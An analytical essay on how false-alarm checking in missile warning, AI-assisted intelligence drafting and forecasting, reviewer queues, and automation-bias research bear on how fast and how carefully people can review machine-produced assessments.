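NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Brown gave Carter a detailed chronology in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

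| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 missiles and quickly jumps to 200 |
| Under 2 | The command sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | The command's screen begins to show 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles, and the duty officer calls a display conference |
| Soon after | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 missiles that have all already landed, and a threat assessment conference begins |
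| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | The Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and showed no attack, so its staff did not know they were sending a warning to the other command posts. Those posts concluded within minutes that the warning was false, because no sensor had detected a launch, the numbers changed without any logical pattern, and their screens showed different attacks.

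Ending the alarm took much longer than recognizing that it was false. According to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. But the Pacific Command's standing procedure was to prepare its airborne command post for takeoff whenever such a conference began. The aircraft took off after the NORAD commander had confirmed that no attack was under way. Rehearsed roles saved time at the start, but they also allowed the response to continue after the alarm was known to be false.

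On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. A software change made after the first incident failed to catch them. This time NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the Strategic Air Command ended its alert after 17 minutes.

The repairs added very little delay to a real warning. GAO reported that NORAD built a separate test facility for $16 million, changed the format of its line checks and installed a display of what it was sending out. The NORAD commander also began to release every outgoing warning. The duty officer at the Strategic Air Command used to have to alert the crews at any sign of attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors first.

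Accounts differ on how dangerous the alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not come close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly and starting the engines did not commit the bombers to an attack. In 1985 GAO officials testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators' conclusion fits the chronology of these two incidents better, since no officer with authority over nuclear weapons seems to have believed the displays for long. But the senators also asked whether the controllers, who had seemed confused even after they knew the data were false, could have recognized a real attack that began during such an incident. The record does not contain enough evidence to answer that question.

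### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Relations were very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the center that received the satellite data, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

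Petrov explained years later that he had not expected the United States to start a war with only five missiles and that he did not trust the new system. Ground radars showed nothing, but they could not have detected missiles so early in their flight. He therefore had to judge the alarm before radar could confirm it or rule it out. He was proved right when the radars still showed nothing after any missiles would have come into view.

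His reasoning was sensible but could have been wrong. The satellites might have detected only part of a larger attack, and he later said he had never been certain. The public account also comes largely from his own interviews, so the case is weaker evidence than the American ones of how a checking procedure performs.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

At 8:07 on the morning of 13 January 2018, people in Hawaii received a message on their phones that a ballistic missile was heading for the islands and that this was not a drill. An employee of the state's emergency management agency had sent it during an unannounced exercise. He told Federal Communications Commission investigators that he had believed the attack was real. The recording he heard included both the word "exercise" and the sentence "This is not a drill." The agency's software did not require a second person to approve the alert.

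The agency could quickly check whether a missile had been launched, because the military was watching for launches. Time's *What If Hawaii's False Missile Alert Had Been Real?* explained that American satellites can detect even a short-range missile's launch, and that radars and ships would help track it. Within about three minutes, a state official confirmed with the military's Pacific Command that there was no missile.

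The correction did not reach the public's phones until 8:45. The agency had a prepared message for an attack but none for a false alarm. Its staff posted on social media after about 13 minutes, consulted federal officials about using the alert system for a correction, and then had to write the message. The operators Hayes described had better instructions, which required anyone who released a false report to send a cancellation message immediately and reopen the telephone conference to announce it.

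### How far the method carries over

Missile warning officers can review a warning in minutes because they only have to decide whether a missile is flying toward territory they must protect. They have rehearsed who decides and whom to call, and their evidence comes from instruments that fail in different ways. The missile's flight path also settles the question quickly. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and the possible tracks for one of them at first included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the threat conference ended after five minutes, when the officers knew that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory.

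An adversary's intentions are much harder to check with a second sensor. Another satellite could not have settled the dispute over Saddam's plans in July 1990. When agencies rely on the same few reports about a leader's plans, their agreement may add little, because an error in those reports could mislead them all. Analysts also get little practice, since one may see only a few threatened invasions in a career.

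Parts of the method can still help. Officials can break a question about intentions into smaller ones, such as whether a division has moved its ammunition and field hospitals forward, and use images and intercepts to answer those within hours. They can decide in advance which officer gives the verdict, what the confidence terms mean and how to withdraw a warning. They still won't know what a leader will decide, but they can focus their argument on that question instead of on the facts.

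The same limit affects proposals to train people to trust faster software. Convery (2021), in *Ensuring Decision Advantage on the Future Battlefield*, argued that analysts should compare AI results with their own in peacetime until the software has proved reliable. This is a good plan for finding mobile missile launchers in satellite images, because analysts can check many examples. It is less well suited to judging intentions, because there would be few cases to compare and the analysts' own answers might be wrong.

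### Official positions on AI and nuclear decisions

Governments made their main public commitments on AI and nuclear weapons between 2022 and 2024. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year. The word "informing" appears to extend the promise to the warning that precedes a launch order, as well as the order itself.

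In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not mention warning. The following month, Congress wrote into the annual defense law that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. A new administration can replace a posture review on its own, but it needs Congress to change a law.

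Russia does not appear to have made a comparable public pledge. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter that could launch a semi-automatic strike under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and a loss of contact with Soviet leaders. Even then, according to the National Security Archive, a few officers in a bunker would have sent the launch orders.

American commanders want AI to help with warning. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, said that it could help them process information and give leaders more time, but that it must never make the decision. Software that sorts sensor data could well reduce the time officers spend on assessment, which would give the president that much longer to decide.

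None of these commitments requires the person in the loop to have independent evidence. In November 1979, the people at NORAD's screens could not immediately tell the test data from an attack. The officers who could tell were receiving data that had not passed through the faulty system. Designers who use AI to merge satellite and radar data into a single assessment could remove that safeguard, even if a person still makes the final judgment. They could preserve it by continuing to send each sensor's data separately to the command posts, but officers would still have to look at that data after the software had given them an answer.

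## What does AI speed up, and what still has to wait?

Software that merges satellite and radar data does one narrow task. Intelligence agencies now use AI on a much wider range of material, including photographs, intercepts and foreign news, and have begun drafting with it. AI has done much less to speed up the interagency coordination that follows. How much time it saves overall depends on how long coordination takes and how many more drafts need it.

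### What the agencies use in late 2026

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) appears to have gone furthest in releasing work that nobody has checked individually. In June 2025 its then-director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described a template labeled "machine-generated GEOINT," short for geospatial intelligence. According to Breaking Defense, he said that "no human hands" took part in the template or in sending it out. ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel* reported that the agency was by then producing such items routinely. In practice, these items have standing approval for release. The label shows that nobody checked the item, but not how often such items are wrong.

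Imagery is a sensible place to start because analysts can check a machine's count of aircraft at an airfield against the photograph, and can do this for thousands of past cases. Even with imagery, people still handle much of the output. In ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, NGA official Markham said the agency wanted to cut some workflows from hours to minutes, but that the information would go to analysts first. Algorithms are still worse than analysts at interpreting context.

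Some of NGA's speed has little to do with AI. In remarks published by NGA, Whitworth said the agency's operations center announces new imagery by voice within seconds or minutes, without prompting from him or other leaders. The center is fast because he gave its officers the authority to release what they see.

Open-source work has also moved quickly. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to summarize public material and answer analysts' questions about it. Summaries of public material usually skip the slow step of protecting a clandestine service's source. A commentary in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, also described National Security Agency software that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages. The Defense Intelligence Agency has put a language model called ChatDIA on a top-secret network, according to ExecutiveBiz.

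Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, reported that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 told the agencies to buy and deploy AI faster. At the end of that month, CIA director John Ratcliffe criticized a culture that had "too often emphasized process over speed" (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026). He said that buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take as long as 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security assessment, and that he wanted most purchases finished within six months. He gave no figures for how long the CIA takes to review an intelligence assessment.

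### What the CIA's deputy director disclosed

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, disclosed on 9 April 2026 that the agency had used AI to produce an intelligence report for the first time. He was speaking at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security. Accounts of the speech differ on whether any person was involved in producing the report.

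Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), which covered the event, said only that the agency had used AI to generate a report. Politico's story, which the blog Simple News Channel republished as *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), called it the first "autonomous" one. The description grew stronger as other outlets repeated it. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which credited Politico, called the report "fully autonomous." Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said it was written "without human involvement," though it added that the report "may be" the first of its kind. The event's hosts called the report "AI-assisted" in SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*.

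None of these accounts quoted Ellis's own sentence about the report. The later ones add little, since they rest at least partly on Politico. The hosts had good reason to make the news sound impressive but chose the most modest word, which makes that word more credible. Still, "AI-assisted" could describe a report that an officer completely rewrote, and "autonomous" could describe one that software wrote and an officer approved. The public record doesn't show whether anyone read the report before its release, or who received it.

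It may not have been finished intelligence. In Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), a blogger who attended called it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the CIA's clandestine service. Nobody else seems to have confirmed that detail. If the blogger is right, the software may have written up raw reporting, which doesn't go through interagency coordination the way an estimate does.

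Ellis said that within a couple of years every CIA analytic platform will have AI "co-workers," which he called "a kind of classified version of generative AI." Defense One quoted him as saying that they "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. The same reporter's version of the story for Government Executive (2026) added that people would remain part of the process. Ellis expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

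Checking a draft against standards looks like a good use of software, since several of the standards in Directive 203 concern things visible on the page. Drafting key judgments is harder to separate from thinking. An analyst who starts from a machine's sentence has to catch faults in wording they didn't write, such as the use of "has" in place of "we judge" that marred the 2002 Iraq estimate.

### How accurate AI forecasts are

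Software that could predict events would save more time than software that only writes. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a study for SCSP and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints or their consequences. The study is based on a review of three years of research, a look at commercial tools, and interviews with officials and technical experts in the United States and Britain.

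According to the study, a model has few good examples to learn from because wars and coups are rare and the records of them are patchy and inconsistent. Events also depend on individuals whose choices may be impulsive or well hidden. The study's example was the Tunisian fruit seller who set himself on fire and triggered the Arab Spring. Data on food prices might have shown that Tunisia was vulnerable, but no amount of it would have identified him.

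The study also mentioned apparent successes. The company Rhombus Power reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and an American military system called Raven Sentry predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. These cases are hard to assess without knowing how often each system gave false alarms. Balakrishnan and her co-authors were more hopeful about two modest uses: tracking indicators of conflict risk and listing possible outcomes immediately after a shock, especially in countries that few analysts follow. They wanted analysts to compare a model's output with other data points rather than treat it as finished intelligence.

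Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* similarly distinguished summarizing and combining documents, which language models could already do, from highly accurate prediction of geopolitical change, which remained "largely aspirational."

General-purpose models have improved since then, and forecasting tournaments measure their ability more exactly than case studies do. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs ForecastBench, which regularly gives language models new questions and scores the answers as outcomes become clear. The questions cover subjects such as economic data, armed conflict and events on prediction markets. In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters still led, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of about 0.08 against about 0.10 for the best model. The leading models had already passed the general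 public. The institute projected that if the trend stayed linear, the best model would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026, with a range from late 2025 to early 2028. Professional forecasters also clearly beat bots in a contest that Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran in the second quarter of 2025.

On that evidence, a good model in late 2026 is probably a better forecaster than most people and may be close to the best human forecasters. It can also answer the same question every hour at little cost, which no panel of experts will do. This could have helped before the Soviet invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia, when the agencies had no recent coordinated estimate. A system that asked the same question about every country each morning would at least have put a numerical forecast on record for somebody to dispute.

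A low Brier score is weak evidence that a system can give warning, however. Suppose that 5 percent of the events on a list happen. A forecaster who answers "5 percent" to every question will have an average score of

0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475.

That is better than the 0.08 superforecasters scored on a different set of questions, but it would never issue a warning. To judge a warning system, officials need to know how it scored on the rare questions where something happened, and how many false alarms came with its correct warnings.

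Tournament questions also resemble only some intelligence questions. They have clear answers that outsiders can verify, usually before long. The central question of the 2002 Iraq estimate was about a hidden fact, whether the weapons existed at that moment, and the answer came only after an invasion. Governments also try to deceive foreign intelligence agencies, a problem that tournament entrants forecasting next month's inflation rate are unlikely to face. Entrants are given their questions, while intelligence analysts may have to work out what to ask. In 1990 analysts were asking whether Saddam Hussein would seize a disputed oil field when they needed to ask whether he would seize all of Kuwait.

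### Why faster drafting saves so little time

Suppose that an estimate takes T days from request to release and that drafting takes up a share s of that time. If software makes drafting k times faster, the drafting time falls from Ts to Ts/k, and the remaining time, T(1 − s), stays the same. The new total is

T(1 − s + s/k).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors. For an estimate that takes 60 days, with 30 percent of the time spent on drafting, a hundredfold speed-up gives

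60 × (0.7 + 0.003) = 42.2 days.

Instant drafting would give 42 days. The table shows the same 60-day estimate under other assumptions.

| Share of time spent drafting | Days if drafting is 10 times faster | Days if drafting is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| 30 percent | 43.8 | 42.2 |
| 50 percent | 33.0 | 30.3 |

The first tenfold increase in drafting speed brings most of the time savings. After that, a better model may improve the text but hardly changes the delivery date. Managers would save more time by shortening the other steps. If drafting takes 30 percent of a 60-day process, instant drafting would save 18 days, while halving the other 42 days would save 21.

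The 30 percent is only an illustration, and the real share is hard to determine. The draft of the 2007 terrorism estimate took about seven months to reach the other agencies, but not all of that time was spent writing. If software could do half of those seven months' work almost instantly, an estimate that took eight and a half months would still take about five. Software could certainly compile old judgments, which the 2004 review found to be much of the drafters' work.

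The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that AI helps nobody except the drafter. A reviewer could use the same tools to find what changed since the last draft, or to pull up reports that contradict a sentence. Suppose that drafting takes 30 percent of the time and becomes a hundred times faster, reading and commenting take another 30 percent and become twice as fast, and the remaining 40 percent is spent waiting for meetings, source checks and the agency heads. The total is then

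60 × (0.003 + 0.15 + 0.4) = 33.2 days.

Of those 33 days, 24 are the waiting, which no language model shortens by writing or reading faster.

The same arithmetic applies to shorter products. According to the commentary in The Cipher Brief, an analyst may now receive a machine-generated correlation in seconds and still wait hours or days for other agencies, source validation or approval. If finding the connection used to take four hours and the wait takes 48, AI cuts the total from 52 hours to about 48. AI can save a larger share of the time on an item for the President's Daily Brief, because the drafter's work fills much of the day.

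### The reviewer's queue

The speed-up formula applies to one document at a time. Agencies that draft faster will probably also draft more, and the same reviewers will have to read the extra drafts.

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer who takes items in order. Items arrive at random, an average of *a* a day, and the reviewer clears an average of *c* a day, though some take longer than others. In the long run, the queue must grow from n items to n + 1 as often as it shrinks from n + 1 to n. Each queue length is therefore a/c times as likely as the length one shorter, which makes the average number of items on the desk a/(c − a). Dividing that by the number arriving each day gives the average time an item spends with the reviewer:

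1/(c − a) days.

For a reviewer who clears ten items a day, the results are as follows.

| Items arriving per day | Average number on the desk | Average days from arrival to clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 19 | 2 |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

A reviewer who receives 9.5 items a day is only 19 percent busier than one who receives eight, but each item takes four times as long to come back. Delays build up before the reviewer runs out of capacity because arrivals are uneven, and an idle hour on a quiet morning can't be saved for a busy afternoon. If items arrived at regular intervals and each took the same time to review, none would have to wait unless more than ten arrived a day. Real arrivals are probably more bunched than the model assumes, since a crisis makes many people write at once.

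Suppose a reviewer can check ten items a day, and AI doubles the drafters' output from eight items a day to 16. The backlog grows by six items a day, so after 20 working days the reviewer has about 120 items waiting, or twelve days' work. Readers wait longer for each item even though drafting is faster. Reviewers under that pressure could spend less time on each item, and might check it less thoroughly.

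Alerts create the same problem. Greg Ryckman, an adviser to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a conference in August 2026 that AI should help analysts find anomalies faster while preserving human judgment and accountability, according to INSA (2026), an industry association that co-hosted the event. A system that watches 1,000 indicators and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of them each day produces ten false alarms a day. Checking those would take all the capacity of the reviewer in the example, leaving none for real alarms. Software can filter the alarms first, but then nobody sees what the filter wrongly discards.

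When 9.5 items arrive a day, adding a second reviewer who shares the same queue cuts the average time in review from two days to about an eighth of a day. But reviewers from different agencies are not interchangeable, so an extra analyst elsewhere does not shorten the queue at the office that checks the sources.

Reviewing urgent items first speeds them up but delays the rest. Suppose that two of the 9.5 daily items are urgent and the reviewer stops other work to handle them. Those two take an eighth of a day on average and the rest take two and a half days, so the overall average is still two days. This works well if somebody can tell on arrival which items are urgent, but an important item that looks routine will take longer than it would have without the priority rule.

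In the 2026 air campaign against Iran, AI combined data in support of strikes on roughly 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the commentary in The Cipher Brief, or about 340 a day. If each target had taken one person an hour, the work would have filled 43 eight-hour shifts a day. A military at war can assign 43 people to that work, but the agencies that coordinate estimates have only a handful of specialists on each subject.

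### Proposals to replace the intelligence cycle

Some officials conclude that the whole intelligence cycle is out of date. In this textbook sequence, agencies collect information, process it, analyze it and send the result to decision-makers. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) proposes replacing it with a process in which all of these steps happen at once. Grunspan is a retired CIA officer, and her co-authors work on the agency's digital strategy. The paper appeared in the CIA's professional journal but gives their own views, not the agency's.

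One proposal would organize officers and AI systems into small teams that share data continuously and act within their mission without referring decisions to superiors. In the first of three phases, AI would take over repetitive work while people check its output. It would then become a collaborator that combines data from many sources, and finally a strategic partner that monitors events and helps shape what adversaries do. People would still oversee the AI and make the final decisions.

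The proposal would reduce waiting, since much of the delay in an estimate comes from passing a text between offices. But the three CIA writers did not explain how another agency would object to a team's judgment, or where a reader would find the objection. Dissent now depends on a draft that stays unchanged long enough for people to disagree with it. The writers also acknowledged that their ideas rely on substantial advances in AI, so the proposal is more a research plan than a procedure an agency could adopt next year.

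Russo (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, objected that the plan risks blurring the line between analysis and advocacy, because the same process would assess an adversary and try to influence him. This is a serious objection because a team that designed an operation has a stake in concluding that it is working, and would be reviewing the evidence itself. Having an outside office check the assessments might make mixing the two roles tolerable, but it would bring back some of the delay.

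*After the Intelligence Cycle*, by a group of private-sector practitioners in The Cipher Brief, went further, arguing that agencies publish finished reports at intervals only because continuous analysis used to be too laborious. In its model, analysts record each judgment as structured data, along with its sources and the weight given to each, and software updates the overall picture as news arrives. Customers can query the current view at any time. Each recorded judgment stays unchanged so that anyone can later score it against events.

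The scoring is the strongest part of the idea, and it doesn't require anyone to abandon the cycle. The practitioners said that recording judgments does not in itself make analysts more accurate, and that they had yet to show results over a long period. But they were wrong to claim that accuracy becomes measurable for the first time in history, because Mandel and Barnes had already measured it for the Canadian analysts.

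The practitioners also left judgment to people. Their reason was that a language model can explain its conclusion fluently, but nobody can rely on that explanation as a true record of how the model reached it. Reviewers who read a draft's reasoning therefore learn less from it when a machine wrote the draft, though they can still check whether the cited reports support the claim.

The comparison with a trading desk fails in two ways. Traders can see their mistakes in market prices within minutes, whereas an intelligence judgment may go uncorrected for years. A trader's position also belongs to one firm, while an estimate represents many agencies, each of which must be able to stand behind it. The agencies approve specific wording, so a revised text needs new approval. If software revises the text every hour, a reviewer who can clear ten versions a day will never keep up with the 24 it produces.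 The agencies could let most revisions pass without approval, but they would then need a rule for deciding which changes alter the judgment.

The Cipher Brief commentary on uneven modernization took a position between these proposals and the present system. It argued that agencies are speeding up some steps but not others, so faster collection overwhelms coordination and faster analysis piles up before release. It recommended that leaders decide which steps to accelerate together and redesign the standards for sourcing and confidence without abandoning them. Ellis has said that analysts are already working out how to validate and cite what AI gives them. The queue calculation supports the commentary's main point, because speeding up one step can slow the whole process when the next step is nearly at capacity.

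The same commentary described a hypothetical ambassador with 30 minutes before a meeting with a foreign counterpart. He asks an AI system for the latest threat picture, tests an assumption against other scenarios and receives a validated assessment before the meeting starts. The commentary did not explain who would validate the assessment. A reviewer who clears ten items in an eight-hour day spends an average of 48 minutes on each, so even a reviewer with no other items waiting would usually finish after the meeting had begun.

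## How well do people check a machine's work when they are hurried?

A reviewer who needs 48 minutes to check an assessment can still approve it in ten. What he misses depends partly on automation bias, which takes two forms. If the software miscounts and an analyst therefore reports that a tank battalion has left its base, he has made an error of commission. If the battalion has left but nobody looks because no alert came, that is an error of omission. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have found both errors among people using older automation in aviation and monitoring tasks, and automation bias in medical diagnosis with AI.

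People can also reject a machine's advice when it is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Telling reviewers to distrust the machine would therefore not be enough.

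The usual explanation of automation bias is limited attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military found that people were especially likely to skip independent checks when they had a lot to think about, according to a summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). A deadline should then make checking worse, and in some respects it does.

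### Less careful, but about as accurate

In the usual experiment, participants work through cases whose answers the researchers already know. Some work alone, and others get advice from a machine that the researchers have set to be wrong in a certain share of cases. A few studies also give some participants a deadline. The researchers record how long each answer takes, how often it is right, and how often participants copy bad advice.

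Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues ran the clearest test of a deadline in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023). In their main experiment, 316 people recruited online spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for imaginary sick aliens, using written rules and a list of symptoms. The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an inferior but acceptable one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. An inferior medicine earned half credit, so a person who copied every recommendation would score 0.70. Participants under time pressure saw one timer for the whole session and another that suggested spending a minute on each puzzle.

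| Help from the AI | Deadline | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Share of bad advice copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice shown at the start | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41 percent |
| Advice shown at the start | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59 percent |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36 percent |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44 percent |

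People who saw the AI's advice at the start worked almost twice as fast under the deadline, and their score hardly changed, but they copied much more of the bad advice. Hurried people without AI did far worse than hurried people with it, so taking the AI away would have been a poor remedy. Asking people to answer before they saw the advice reduced the copying but added 14 seconds per puzzle for hurried participants.

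A hurried person can catch fewer of a machine's errors and still be right just as often, because he also accepts more of its correct claims. Suppose a reviewer must accept or reject 100 machine-written claims, 70 of them true. With plenty of time, he accepts 60 of the true claims and rejects 18 of the 30 false ones, so he is right 78 times. In a hurry, he accepts 67 of the true claims and rejects only 11 of the false ones, so he is again right 78 times, but he has let through 19 false claims instead of 12. An agency that tracked only his accuracy would not see that increase.

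An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, gave weaker results. Each person worked with and without the clocks in alternating five-minute blocks, and the clocks did not significantly increase how often people copied advice shown at the start. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked under the clocks kept working the same way after the clocks were removed. If analysts do the same, the habits they learn on daily briefing items may carry over to papers they have weeks to finish.

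The effect of a deadline also depends on which step it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues described another team's study in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. When they had little time to reconsider the answer they had committed to, they usually relied on the AI less. An analyst who has already finished a draft might likewise resist a late machine warning.

### Cadets, pathologists and radiologists

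Most of the military evidence comes from an exercise in identifying aircraft. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether a plane was friendly or hostile. Participants then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. After AI advice, people with a moderate knowledge of AI changed their answers most often, an estimated 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and 16 percent for those with the most.

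Everybody had either ten or seven seconds to identify each plane, so the study cannot show the effect of a deadline by itself. People changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which combined less time with more obscured pictures. The advice was right half the time, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same exercise to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the survey group followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. These are shares of all trials, including those with correct advice. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences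 such as age and knowledge of AI, the rates were about 18 and 8 percent.

The cadets may have resisted bad advice because they could do the task. In practice rounds they were right 77 percent of the time, against 52 percent for the public, which is about what guessing would give. People who are guessing have little reason to stick with their own answers. But the difference in how the two groups handled bad advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill probably does not explain all of it. West Point teaches cadets about AI and its limits, but the groups also differed in nationality and in the year they took part. Kahn and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove that training caused the difference.

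The study's figures on algorithm aversion are harder to accept. The researchers counted cadets as rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. Only about half the trials had correct advice, so these counts would mean that both groups rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The counts probably include many people who kept their first answer because it was already right. I would not conclude from them that military training has no effect on algorithm aversion.

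Medical experiments come closer to expert work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, measured how far people moved their estimates toward the AI's. Someone who first estimates that 40 percent of the cells in a sample are cancerous, then sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 50, has moved half the distance. People gave the AI's advice significantly more weight under time pressure. Time pressure clearly hurt their performance when they worked without AI, but the drop was less evident when they had its help. The researchers thought the extra reliance probably made the AI's errors more harmful. These results broadly match those from the alien puzzles.

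Experts can also make serious mistakes without a special deadline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 percent to 46 percent among the most experienced. A product that misled readers so often would probably lose their trust in ordinary use, so the figures may overstate the danger.

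### The Patriot shootings

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both men aboard. Less than two weeks later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attributed the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

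The British inquiry found that the crew who fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. They had trained mainly to recognize threats and much less to spot false alarms. The software had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and waiting would have looked like a risk to their lives.

Automation bias among the crew is at most part of the explanation. They had little independent evidence with which to contradict the machine, and their organization had taught them to go along with it. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if official procedures tell people to trust a system more than it deserves, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures. An intelligence agency that gives a system standing approval similarly decides how much its analysts should trust it, and they may later have only minutes to question it.

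### A software company that doubled its output

Laboratory experiments last minutes, too short to show how people adapt over months at work. The best long record comes from programming. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

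Over ten months, monthly requests per active developer at the company rose from about 21 to 44, and the total number of requests tripled. The number of reviewers grew only by half, so each had about twice as many requests to read. The simple queue model assumes that reviewers spend the same time on each item however many are waiting, but these reviewers did not.

| Measure | Before or early in the period | By the end |
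|---|---|---|
| Requests that at least one person reviewed | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| Requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39 percent | 21 percent |
| Requests that people approved without comment | About 50 percent | About 50 percent |
| Requests that software reviewed | About 19 percent | About 84 percent |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Yet the share of requests merged fell only slightly, from 91 to 85 percent. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly.

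Those rates say less about the quality of review than a manager might hope. A merge rate shows how often reviewers approve, and it will stay high if they stop reading closely. A revert rate is better evidence because it depends on what happens after the merge, but somebody must first notice the fault. The rate is roughly

share of changes with a serious fault × chance that someone notices × chance that they undo the change instead of patching it.

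In an invented example, 4 percent of code changes are faulty, and people notice half of the faults and undo half of those they notice. The revert rate is then 1 percent. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8 percent, but people notice only a quarter of the faults and still undo half of those, the revert rate is still 1 percent. People would plausibly notice a smaller share of faults if fewer of them read the code.

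He and colleagues looked for other signs of trouble. After merging an AI-written request, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code within a week or two than to open a new feature. This is fairly reassuring, although the researchers could not see which files each fix touched. They estimated that a developer using as much AI as people did in April 2026 submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, but only 1.8 times as many requests of all kinds. They could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. They concluded that there was no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they could not rule out some harm.

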